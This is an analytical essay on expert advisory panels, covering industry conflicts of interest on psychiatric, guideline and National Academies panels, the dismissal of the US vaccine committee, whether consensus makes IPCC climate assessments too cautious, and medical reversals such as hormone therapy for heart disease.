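The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which doctors, insurers and courts use to decide what counts as a psychiatric disorder. The association did not publish its panel members' financial ties for the fourth edition but made disclosure mandatory for the fifth. Cosgrove and Krimsky found that 57% of the fourth edition's task force and 69% of the fifth's had ties to drug companies.

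Under the task force, 13 panels with 141 members revised the diagnoses. On three-quarters of these panels, most members had ties. The share of members with ties was highest on panels for disorders treated mainly with drugs: 8 of 12 for mood disorders, 10 of 12 for psychotic disorders and all 7 for sleep disorders.

The association's rules let members take up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug company shares. Members did not have to disclose unrestricted research grants or the size of any payment. No member reported belonging to a speakers' bureau, through which companies pay doctors to give talks about their products. Cosgrove and Krimsky searched online and found that 15% of members had disclosed elsewhere that they served on such bureaus or company advisory boards.

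American companies must now report their payments to doctors to a public database, so researchers studying the 2022 revision, DSM-5-TR, did not have to rely on members' own disclosures. Davis, Diianni and colleagues found in *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* that 55 of the 92 US physicians who contributed (60%) had received payments between 2016 and 2019, totaling $14.2 million.

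The breakdown of the payments makes the total less alarming. According to BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry*, 70% of the money was research funding, and the most common type of payment was for food and drink. Only two of the six task force members in the database had received anything, $196 and $793. The 60% figure therefore counts people who received only a few meals the same as people with large contracts. But a scientist whose laboratory depends on company grants may have more to lose than one who gives an occasional paid talk. The database leaves out contributors who were not physicians or who worked abroad.

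In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) examined 16 publications by panels that define diseases, covering 14 common conditions. Ten publications widened the definition of a disease, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. On the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had industry ties, typically to seven companies each. People with ties led twelve of those panels.

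One of these panels created the category of "pre-hypertension", for people whose blood pressure had previously counted as normal. Each of three companies that sold blood pressure drugs had ties to 8 of the panel's 11 members. The panel cited studies linking blood pressure in this range to later illness, so its decision had a scientific basis. But none of the 16 publications rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition could do, such as unnecessary treatment.

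Moynihan and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether ties to industry lead panels to widen definitions, because they had no comparison group. On the one panel that clearly narrowed a definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties.

Disclosures also miss some ties. In Denmark, Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (*Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, 2013) checked author names from 45 guidelines on drug treatments against a public register. They found that 53% of the authors had conflicts, and that 43 of the guidelines had at least one conflicted author.

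### Three disputed National Academies panels

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine published a report on pain that argued for wider access to treatment, while opioid abuse was rising. An investigation by the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel and MedPage Today, carried in the Press Herald, found that 9 of the panel's 19 experts had had financial connections to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of their work on the report. Makers of pain treatments had also helped put the subject on the agenda by lobbying for the law that required the report, as had pain organisations with opioid industry funding. Several members of those organisations then joined the panel.

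The Academies were more cautious with a later opioid panel. In 2016 they withdrew nominees after questions about the nominees' links to industry, according to KSL's *Painkiller panel drops experts linked to pharma industry*. A senator had complained that two nominees had served in professional societies funded by drugmakers, a tie that a rule on personal income would not cover.

Also in 2016, a 20-member committee on genetically engineered crops reported that it had found no conflicts of interest among its members. *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies’ genetically engineered crop study* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) found that six of them had financial conflicts. Five had received company research funding, and five had patents or patent applications. Krimsky and Schwab counted interests from the three years before the study, while the Academies looked at current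 ones, but this explains little of the difference, because five of the six had patents or company funding while they served. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that opposes engineered crops, so the critics had a conflict of their own. Readers can still check their findings against patent records and journal disclosures.

The third dispute concerned cancer drugs and other medicines sold in vials too large for most patients. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, spent $753 million in 2019 on the portions that doctors threw away. Congress asked the Academies for advice, and their report, *Medications in Single-Dose Vials* (2021), recommended against trying to recover the money and said Medicare should stop tracking the waste.

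The National Academies' report disclosed "unavoidable" conflicts for two of the committee's 14 members. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that at least seven others had current or past drug company ties that the report did not mention. One was an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while he served on the committee. Another had been due an estimated $1.4 million from the 2019 sale of a drug company on whose board she sat, according to KHN's *National Academies' Report Took Pharma-Friendly Stance After Millions in Gifts From Drugmakers*. Both told KHN that they had reported their relationships to the Academies.

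The Academies replied that these two members had no "current" conflicts during the study. This is hard to reconcile with the work for Merck, unless the Academies thought a lawsuit about something else was irrelevant. KHN also found that drugmakers had given the Academies at least $10 million since 2015. The Academies pointed out that federal money had paid for this study, which rules out direct industry sponsorship but does not remove the institutional conflict.

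The advice may still have been sound. One of the two members later argued that companies would raise their prices to make up for any refunds. But the Academies' report did not mention that he had consulted for about a dozen drug companies. Readers would have had to find this in disclosures he made in medical journals.

The Academies had already tightened their rules by printing conflict disclosures in their reports from 2017, as Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. POGO wants them to extend the disclosure period from five years to ten, and wants past ties to disqualify people unless the Academies publish a reason for an exception.

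### Do ties change conclusions?

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed 21 studies that compared documents written by people with and without conflicts. They calculated how much more often documents by people with conflicts favoured a drug or device, expressed as a relative risk, where 1 means no difference.

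| Type of document | Documents pooled | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If 50 of every 100 documents without financial conflicts favoured a drug, the combined estimate implies that about 63 of every 100 with conflicts would do so. All four separate estimates point in the same direction, but each interval includes 1, so none rules out chance on its own. The combined interval excludes 1, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and it mixes quite different kinds of document.

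The larger problem is that 15 of the 21 studies may have compared documents that differed in more than conflicts of interest. Suppose one drug is a real advance and another barely works. The first drug's company has more trials to run and hires more experts, and panels recommend its drug because it is better. Conflicts and favourable advice would then occur together even if the conflicts had swayed nobody. Companies may also hire experts who liked their products before being paid.

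The studies could also underestimate the effect. If authors hide their ties, researchers will put some conflicted documents in the comparison group, which makes the two groups look more alike. Under GRADE, observational evidence of such a small effect has low certainty at best.

There is even less evidence on intellectual conflicts. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study, of 12 guidelines, in which guidelines with radiologist authors were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine breast screening (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Moynihan and colleagues also cite a study of US drug advisory committees by Lurie and others, which found no significant correlation between members' financial conflicts and vote outcomes.

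A better test would adapt the method that Shekelle and colleagues used to see whether panels agree. Researchers could form several panels of people with ties and several of similar people without them, give all the panels the same systematic review and compare their recommendations. This would show whether choosing panellists without ties changes the advice, which is what a guideline body needs to know, although it would not prove that money had changed anyone's mind.

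Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises readers to rely mainly on documents by authors without financial conflicts. That is sensible when two guidelines are of similar quality, but a lack of financial conflicts is not a good enough reason to prefer a careless guideline to a careful one.

### Which remedies work?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It gives readers useful information but doesn't make the panel more independent, and the share of DSM task force members with industry ties rose after the American Psychiatric Association introduced it. Long lists of every affiliation can also hide the few that matter. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?*, a 2012 editorial by the editors of *PLoS Medicine*, cites evidence from the social sciences that disclosure can make bias worse. One possible reason is that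 people feel freer to push their own view once they have declared an interest.

A recusal rule keeps conflicted members out of decisions their interests affect. Cosgrove and Krimsky proposed a similar rule for the DSM, under which people with ties could advise a panel, but not make decisions, if no independent expert was available. This limits their power, although they can still persuade the people who vote. It is also unclear how consistently organisations apply such rules. *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence* (Graham, Alderson and Stokes, 2015) noted that nobody knew how guideline bodies interpreted their own policies.

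The Institute of Medicine recommended in 2011 that guideline panels have no members with conflicts of interest where possible, and otherwise only a minority, with a chair who has no conflicts. Moynihan and colleagues found little change in panels that published in 2012, where an average of 76% of members had ties, compared with 74% on earlier panels. However, some of the 2012 panels had started work before the recommendation came out.

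Some guideline bodies also break their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* identified 41 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had published at least one guideline in which most members disclosed ties to companies.

Another option is to put methodologists, who are trained to judge studies rather than treat the disease, in charge. They usually have less to gain from a particular drug. In the English experiment on guideline groups, the conclusions of groups with only general practitioners matched the research more often than those of groups that included specialists. This offers some support for the idea, but general practitioners are not methodologists, and the experiment did not test financial ties. Methodologists can also have intellectual conflicts,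 for example over a rating system they helped design.

No one seems to have directly tested whether any of these remedies makes recommendations more accurate. The arguments for them are mostly about caution and public trust. Appointing a chair without conflicts is probably the easiest structural change, since it requires only one suitable person.

### Would strict rules exclude the best experts?

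The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies, points out in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026) that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions, some of which look like conflicts. Such a position may give a panel knowledge it needs. For example, someone who helped run a company's trials may know why patients dropped out, which the published paper might not explain. The partnership therefore rejects rigid rules and judges each case separately.

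A panel can draw on the knowledge of an expert who has a conflict of interest without giving that expert a vote. The NIH consensus conferences worked this way, although their neutral panels depended on the planners who chose the speakers.

There may also be more independent experts than organisations assume. Of the 92 US physicians who worked on DSM-5-TR, 37 had no industry payments recorded in the database, and the association evidently considered them qualified. Specialists also have no special authority over the value judgements a panel makes, such as how much nausea a patient should accept to avoid a stroke.

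The argument for keeping conflicted experts is stronger in small fields, where nearly everyone who understands a device may have worked for its maker. For common conditions such as depression or high blood pressure, a panel of a dozen should be able to find seven qualified members without ties. Intellectual conflicts need different treatment. A rule against anyone with a published opinion would exclude most people who have studied the question, so the National Academies' approach of disclosing views and balancing them makes more sense.

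### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

An official can also use a charge of conflict of interest to replace a panel whose advice he dislikes. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Insurers and some states base their coverage on its advice. Kennedy called the members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026).

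Federal rules already barred members of such committees from having substantial conflicts. If some members had broken these rules, the usual remedy would have been to remove or recuse them. Dismissing all 17 for conflicts would require evidence about each member. Moynihan's figure of 75% is not evidence about these members, because it comes from panels that other organisations chose under different rules.

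Kennedy then picked the new members himself. He replaced the whole committee in about two days, without the normal outreach or vetting, according to the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist in its account of the later court ruling, *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*. Many of the new members shared his views on vaccines, according to Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*. The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations, without a committee vote.

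The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which the Energy Department also broke with its climate group. The Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced". Murphy wrote that, even on the most generous reading, only 6 of the 15 members at the time appeared to have any meaningful experience in vaccines. He blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the cuts to the childhood schedule.

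The administration appealed only the order against the 13 appointees, so the appeals court could restore them while the rest of Murphy's ruling stands. At a hearing on 6 October, the administration's lawyer argued that the order stopped Kennedy from rebuilding the committee, because a court might block any new members too. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron criticised Murphy for not explaining why he had the legal authority to block the appointees. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* describes the judges as puzzled by parts of the order. The court did not rule immediately after the hearing.

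Murphy based his decision on the new members' qualifications and the way Kennedy chose them, so it does not settle whether the old members had conflicts. Replacing them left the committee with less expertise, and after the March ruling it could not meet at all. It cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third, planned for 21 to 23 October, leaving nobody to vote on recommendations for flu shots and other vaccines.

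The House science committee's 2026 complaint about the National Academies' attribution report also alleged a conflict of interest. Such a charge may be true even if it is politically convenient, so the accuser's motives don't show whether it is true. It is fairer to check whether the accuser names the ties, shows how they bear on the panel's question, and holds replacement panelists to the same standard.

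## Whether consensus makes assessments too cautious

A panel with no conflicts of interest can still publish a misleading text if its members have to agree on every word. Some critics think the IPCC plays down the dangers of climate change for this reason. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* calls its assessments "so large as to be inevitably conservative", because their authors avoid public disagreement and tend to leave out high-end estimates.

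Critics argue that consensus makes assessments too cautious because, if every member must accept the text, the group can publish only the weakest claim that any member insists on.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose five authors are writing a statement that sea level will rise by "at least" a certain amount by 2100. The highest figures they would accept are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 cm. Anyone who accepts "at least 60 cm" must also accept "at least 30 cm", so if all five must agree, the highest figure they can publish is 30 cm. If four of the five were enough, they could publish 40 cm, and a simple majority could publish 50 cm, the median.

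A larger panel makes this worse, because a new member can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Suppose 10% of the scientists in a field would accept nothing above 30 cm. The chance that a randomly chosen panel of n members includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for a panel of five, 79% for 15 and over 99% for 50. The median of a large panel, by contrast, stays close to the median of the field.

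But the weakest claim is not always the lowest number. Suppose the same five authors think the rise will be "at most" 60, 80, 100, 120 and 200 cm. The fifth author will not rule out 200 cm, so the only range they can all accept is 30 to 200 cm, which is vague but not too low. If each member can instead veto outcomes they consider unsupported, the first author strikes out everything above 60 cm and the fifth strikes out everything below 90 cm, which leaves the group no range to publish.

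Publishing dissents is another way to avoid excessive caution. The group could publish "at least 50 cm" and let two members disagree in print. Or it could publish 30 cm and add that one author in five expects at least 90 cm. Everyone can sign that addition because it only reports what a colleague thinks.

Real panels are less rigid than this example, since both the IPCC and the National Academies have ways to put disagreement on record.

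### Three ways to get it wrong

Critics who call an assessment too cautious may mean different things. Suppose the evidence best supports a rise of about 60 cm, probably between 30 and 110 cm, with a small chance of 200 cm.

| Fault | What a report might publish | What would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate is too low | 40 cm, probably 10 to 90 cm | Outcomes fall above the central estimate much more often than below it |
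| The range is too narrow | 60 cm, probably 50 to 70 cm | Outcomes fall outside the range more often than they should |
| An extreme outcome is missing | 60 cm, probably 30 to 110 cm, with no mention of 200 cm | The evidence at the time supported an outcome that the report omits |

A range that is too narrow is a form of overconfidence, although it also leaves out high-end outcomes. A missing extreme is the hardest fault to detect by waiting, because events could match a report for decades even if it left out a disaster that was possible.

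### Why scientists might avoid drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists lean towards less alarming conclusions, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for claims that provoke strong feelings. Standard statistical tests also limit false alarms more strictly than missed effects. In climate science, political attacks on "alarmists" encourage the same caution.

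This explanation does not depend on unanimity. Brysse and colleagues point to the debate in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. Some geologists resisted the idea partly because it seemed too dramatic, though no policy or industry was at stake and no panel had to sign a text. If individual scientists are already cautious, letting a panel vote will not remove the bias. Brysse and colleagues suspect the tendency is stronger in groups but say this needs more research.

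They also interviewed scientists about assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' own best guesses about future climate were often more pessimistic than those in IPCC reports. Neil Harris, a contributing author to two of the reports, thought each one had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. These remarks suggest that assessments may be too cautious, but nobody can check them without a record of what authors privately believed at the time.

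Other researchers have looked for caution in the wording of assessments. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. The average confidence rating was "medium". In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were only "likely" or "unlikely". The researchers called this tone "remarkably conservative" and blamed the IPCC's own guidance, the complexity of the subject and pressure from hostile critics.

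The count is useful, but it cannot show that the authors were too cautious, because "medium" is the right rating for middling evidence. The count also leaves out most of the firmest findings, which authors can state as facts without a rating. For example, the summary states as fact that human and natural influences on the planet's energy balance have an overall warming effect. It then rates ten separate contributions to that effect, four with high or very high confidence and six with low or medium. Splitting a finding that is certain into separately rated parts therefore lowers the average rating, even if every rating is correct.

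### The missing Antarctic ice

The IPCC's 2007 report is a better test because the panel had to decide how to address a possible disaster. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, sea level would rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. In 2001, the IPCC had judged the sheet stable until 2100 and given a highly uncertain upper limit for its later loss of ice. New observations then showed parts of the sheet changing much faster than in the models.

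According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors of the 2007 report had at least four options:

- Use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their limitations.
- Estimate the ice loss with several simpler methods and publish all the results.
- Present their total for sea-level rise as a probable lower bound.
- Add up the contributions they could calculate well, and assume that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the recently observed rate.

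They took the last option and published a range of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, with a note that it excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. They also said there was no consensus on the long-term future of the ice sheet and gave no estimate for it. Soon after, individual scientists published estimates for 2100 as high as two metres.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, traced this decision through interviews and IPCC documents. They agreed that the new data were the main reason, but found that new writing teams and a new chapter structure also made an estimate harder to produce. Elsewhere in the same assessment, IPCC authors published a wide range for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, despite disagreement, and Working Group II gave a range for the long-term loss of ice from both polar ice sheets.

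The interviews do not support the explanation that pressure to agree produced this outcome, although it resembles the case of the five authors who veto each other's numbers until none remain. Nobody O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Several authors have said they made the best judgement they could with the information available, and research on the simpler methods had not yet passed peer review. The IPCC's preference for established models and published papers may have mattered as much as the need to agree.

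The climate scientist Judith Curry drew a different lesson in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She thought the 2001 report had been overconfident, and that the 2007 report should have explained what had changed and why its authors now knew less. This is a fair criticism, because a reader who compared the two reports could have mistaken the missing estimate for a smaller risk.

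The report did disclose what it had left out, but many readers forgot that note and took the upper figure of 59 cm as a realistic maximum. De Pryck and Hulme's volume points out that a levee built for the middle of the projections is very different from one built for the high end.

### How the projections turned out

If scientists consistently avoid dramatic conclusions, the world should have warmed faster than they projected. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature with the temperatures observed after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. The oldest projection was from 1970 and the newest was from the IPCC's 2001 report.

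A projection can fail because the model gets the physics wrong or because the modelers misjudge future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also divided each model's warming by its change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap. They scaled the results to a doubling of carbon dioxide and compared them.

| Comparison | Consistent with observations | Too much warming | Too little warming |
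|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming for a given forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Researchers who compared past climate models' projections with observations found no sign that the models systematically over- or underestimated warming. James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated it by about 54% in the scenario he considered most plausible, but much of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Once the researchers allowed for this, the projection matched observations.

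Only three of the 17 projections came from IPCC reports, so the comparison mainly tests climate models and only partly tests consensus. All three were consistent with observations on both measures. Consistency is a lenient standard, because a projection meets it if its difference from observations could be zero, given the uncertainty in both.

The record on sea level is more mixed. Brysse and colleagues relied on comparisons showing that the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's 2001 report had projected less than 2 mm a year. But they also cite a comparison by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who found that the sea had risen by less than the central projection in the IPCC's 1990 report.

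In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the report that came between those two. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* explains that in 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and that the sea rose 9 cm. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the IPCC must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 cm. The projection was good partly because its errors cancelled out.

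More recent sea-level projections have not been too low. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* found that the IPCC's 2013 projections were highly consistent with observations for 2007 to 2018. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) compared the 2013 projections with satellite data region by region. After filtering out natural variability, they found that the observations fell within the projections' 90% range over 96% of the ocean's area, so the regional ranges do not look too narrow. The projections tended to overestimate the rise caused by water added to the ocean, such as melted ice, which is the opposite of what "least drama" would predict.

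Of the three faults, the evidence is strongest for leaving out extreme possibilities. Central estimates of warming have not been systematically low. Those for sea level were too high in 1990, slightly low in 1996 and too low in 2001, which is a weak pattern. Researchers have found little sign that ranges were too narrow, but they have tested few of them. The Antarctic case shows that a major assessment can leave a serious possibility out of its numbers. Brysse and colleagues give a second example, IPCC projections that left out the greenhouse gases thawing permafrost could release. These two examples show that such omissions happen, but are too few to show how often.

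Good projections for the past 30 years are also weak evidence about the risk of ice-sheet collapse. Sea level so far would be almost the same whether a collapse late this century is likely or nearly impossible.

### The case for caution

Scientists have good reason to worry about false alarms. In February 1992, NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, after its researchers had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". But the danger was real, and in early 2011 the Arctic lost as much ozone as the Antarctic does in some years.

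An assessing body has even more to lose, since readers who cannot check its findings rely on its record. After the Himalayan glacier error and the leak of climate scientists' emails, the IPCC set up a task force to restore its credibility, according to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*. But Brysse and colleagues ask what credibility is for if scientists do not use it to warn people of real hazards. Protecting credibility is a good reason to require solid evidence for a central estimate, but a weaker reason to leave out a worst case that the authors clearly label as unlikely. Such labels do not always prevent criticism, since NASA had said only that a hole *could* form and its critics still treated the warning as a failed prediction.

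Critics of the IPCC may also have chosen cases that suit their argument. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of earlier reviews, several of which used much the same data, and they admit that these reviews cover a small part of climate projections. They also counted the omission of permafrost as a bias towards underestimation before anyone could know how large the effect would be. On hurricanes, they found that the IPCC's claims were slightly stronger than those of an independent group of experts, but concluded only that the charge of exaggeration had little support. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the projections before looking at the outcomes and count errors in both directions.

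Some expert bodies have clearly overstated their findings. In the IPCC's 1990 projection, forcing rose 55% faster than it actually did, so the projected warming was also somewhat high. In medicine, guideline panels have often made strong recommendations on very weak evidence. Requiring unanimity weakens a text only when members disagree. If they all share a mistaken belief, nobody insists on a weaker claim, and the panel can agree on one that is too strong.

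### What panels could publish instead

One remedy is to collect each expert's judgement separately and publish the results. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues report that many researchers have urged the IPCC to do this, although nobody knows whether it would change the ratings. The method includes unusual views in the result, but their influence depends on how analysts combine the answers. Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance that sea level will rise by more than a metre and another gives 1%. The ordinary average is 10.5%. The harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest value, is about 2%, so the more sceptical expert largely determines the result.

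Researchers have argued over this choice for ice sheets. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* objects to a method described as preserving the experts' "level of consensus" because the term was never defined. It compares that method, which used harmonic weighting, with equal weighting and performance weighting. Equal weighting counts every expert the same and preserves the spread of their views. Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who did well on test questions with known answers, but doing well on those questions may not make someone good at predicting an unprecedented collapse.

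Analysts can also combine expert judgements with physical evidence. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* used a simple model to estimate how much global warming would trigger rapid Antarctic ice loss. Past climate records and modern measurements gave a 90% range of 1.5 to 7.0°C. Adding expert judgements narrowed it to 1.8 to 5.6°C. The narrower range is an improvement only if the experts were right, and it is still too wide to show whether the threshold is close.

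A simpler remedy is for a panel to report its disagreement. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the 2007 panel could have published the range of possible numbers and said that it had no consensus. Curry would go further and include everything from full models to back-of-the-envelope estimates, with a rough judgement of how likely each one is. Such a range would have included the two-metre possibility, but one eccentric author could stretch it until it is useless. The panel would need to say how many members support each end, and why. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves disagreement implicit, presenting several scenarios without attaching probabilities.

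The IPCC has mostly treated worst cases separately. In line with its 2010 guidance on reporting extremes, it said in 2013 that only a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push sea level substantially above the likely range this century. The sea-level graph in its latest Synthesis Report includes a dashed curve for ice-sheet processes that are unlikely but "cannot be ruled out". The curve shows the 83rd percentile of projections that include these processes under very high emissions.

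Readers can now see the central projection and the possible disaster on the same graph, which deals with the main weakness of the 2007 report. Authors who doubt that a collapse will happen can also accept the curve showing one, since it commits them only to the view that a collapse can't be ruled out. But readers may mistake the curve for a forecast and forget that it depends on both very high emissions and poorly understood processes. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a recent paper, urges the IPCC to keep reporting such extremes in its next assessment and says it may be necessary to plan for at least a metre of rise this century.

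Authors also need a rule for which worst cases to include, since it is hard to rule anything out completely. A reasonable rule would require a published physical mechanism and some evidence that it has operated before or is starting to operate now. By 2007, the observations of faster ice loss would probably have met that standard.

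## Consensus advice that was later reversed

A panel can also be too bold and recommend a treatment that better studies later show to be useless or harmful. Doctors call this a medical reversal. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* distinguishes it from replacement, in which a treatment that works gives way to one that works better. Patients still benefited from a treatment that was later replaced, but after a reversal, doctors have to accept that their patients gained nothing and may have been harmed.

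### How often advice fails

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 of the 363 (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

In *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice*, Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked what happened to each top-rated recommendation from 11 heart guidelines, published between 1998 and 2007, in the next edition. According to a summary by the American College of Cardiology (2014), the new editions kept 80% of the 619 recommendations, weakened or reversed 9% and left out 11%.

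One result suggests that established practice fails almost half the time, and the other suggests that it mostly survives. Both can be true because the first is a share of the practices tested and the second is a share of all practices. Suppose doctors follow 1,000 recommendations and researchers run trials of the 100 they most doubt. If 40 fail, then 40% of the trials end in a reversal, but only 4% of the recommendations have been overturned. The other 900 haven't been tested in these trials, so nobody knows how many would fail.

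Later counts of reversals depend heavily on the choice of denominator. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) reports 396 reversals, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists 64 in cancer journals.

| Count | Share of studies of established practice | Share of all studies of a medical practice |
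|---|---|---|
| One journal, 2001–2010 | 146 of 363 (40%) | 146 of 1,344 (11%) |
| Three journals, up to 2017 | 396 of 1,644 (24%) | 396 of 3,017 (13%) |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 64 of 495 (13%) | 64 of 1,542 (4%) |

The first row covers all study types, while the other two cover only randomised trials. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also removed 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews contradicted. They caution that journal editors' choices may have affected the list.

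Neither approach measures how often consensus advice is wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if doctors used it outside trials, even if no panel had recommended it. Neuman and colleagues counted a recommendation as durable if the next panel repeated it, which a panel may do only because nobody has tested it. The share of recommendations that survived ranged from 15% in one guideline to 94% in another. To measure the failure rate, researchers would have to choose recommendations at random and run a trial of each, which would be very expensive and sometimes unethical.

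### Hormone therapy to prevent heart disease

After menopause, women make much less estrogen and their risk of heart disease rises. Doctors had prescribed estrogen for hot flashes since the 1940s, and by the 1990s many also prescribed it to healthy women to prevent heart disease. They usually added a second hormone, a progestin, because estrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. More than a quarter of American women took estrogen in that decade, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025).

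The American College of Physicians issued a guideline on the preventive use of hormones in December 1992. A team led by Deborah Grady pooled the studies published since 1970 and calculated a 50-year-old woman's lifetime chances of several diseases with and without hormones. The College advised doctors to discuss these estimates with each patient rather than tell every woman to take hormones, and concluded that women at higher risk of heart disease were likely to benefit.

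The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Postmenopausal Hormone Prophylaxis* (1996) cites pooled studies in which women who had ever taken estrogen had 37 to 44% less heart disease. In the Nurses' Health Study, one of the largest, current users had little more than half the risk of women who had never taken it. All of these estimates came from observational studies. There was also a plausible mechanism, since estrogen tablets lowered "bad" cholesterol by 14 to 20% and raised "good" cholesterol by about as much.

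#### The trials

The Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), published in 1998, was the first large trial to test the idea. It enrolled 2,763 women who already had heart disease. Over about four years, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. Grady, whose own review had supported the idea, was one of the investigators.

Defenders of hormones could still argue that treatment had come too late for these women. The Women's Health Initiative, a much larger set of trials funded by the US government, enrolled women without regard to heart disease, and most of them did not have it. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* describes the design: the hormone trials assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or to placebo, and 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy to estrogen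 alone or to placebo. The investigators stopped the combined trial in 2002, after a little over five years, because of breast cancer. The results that year, per 10,000 women per year, were:

| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or death from heart disease | 37 | 30 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 8 more |
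| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | 6 fewer |
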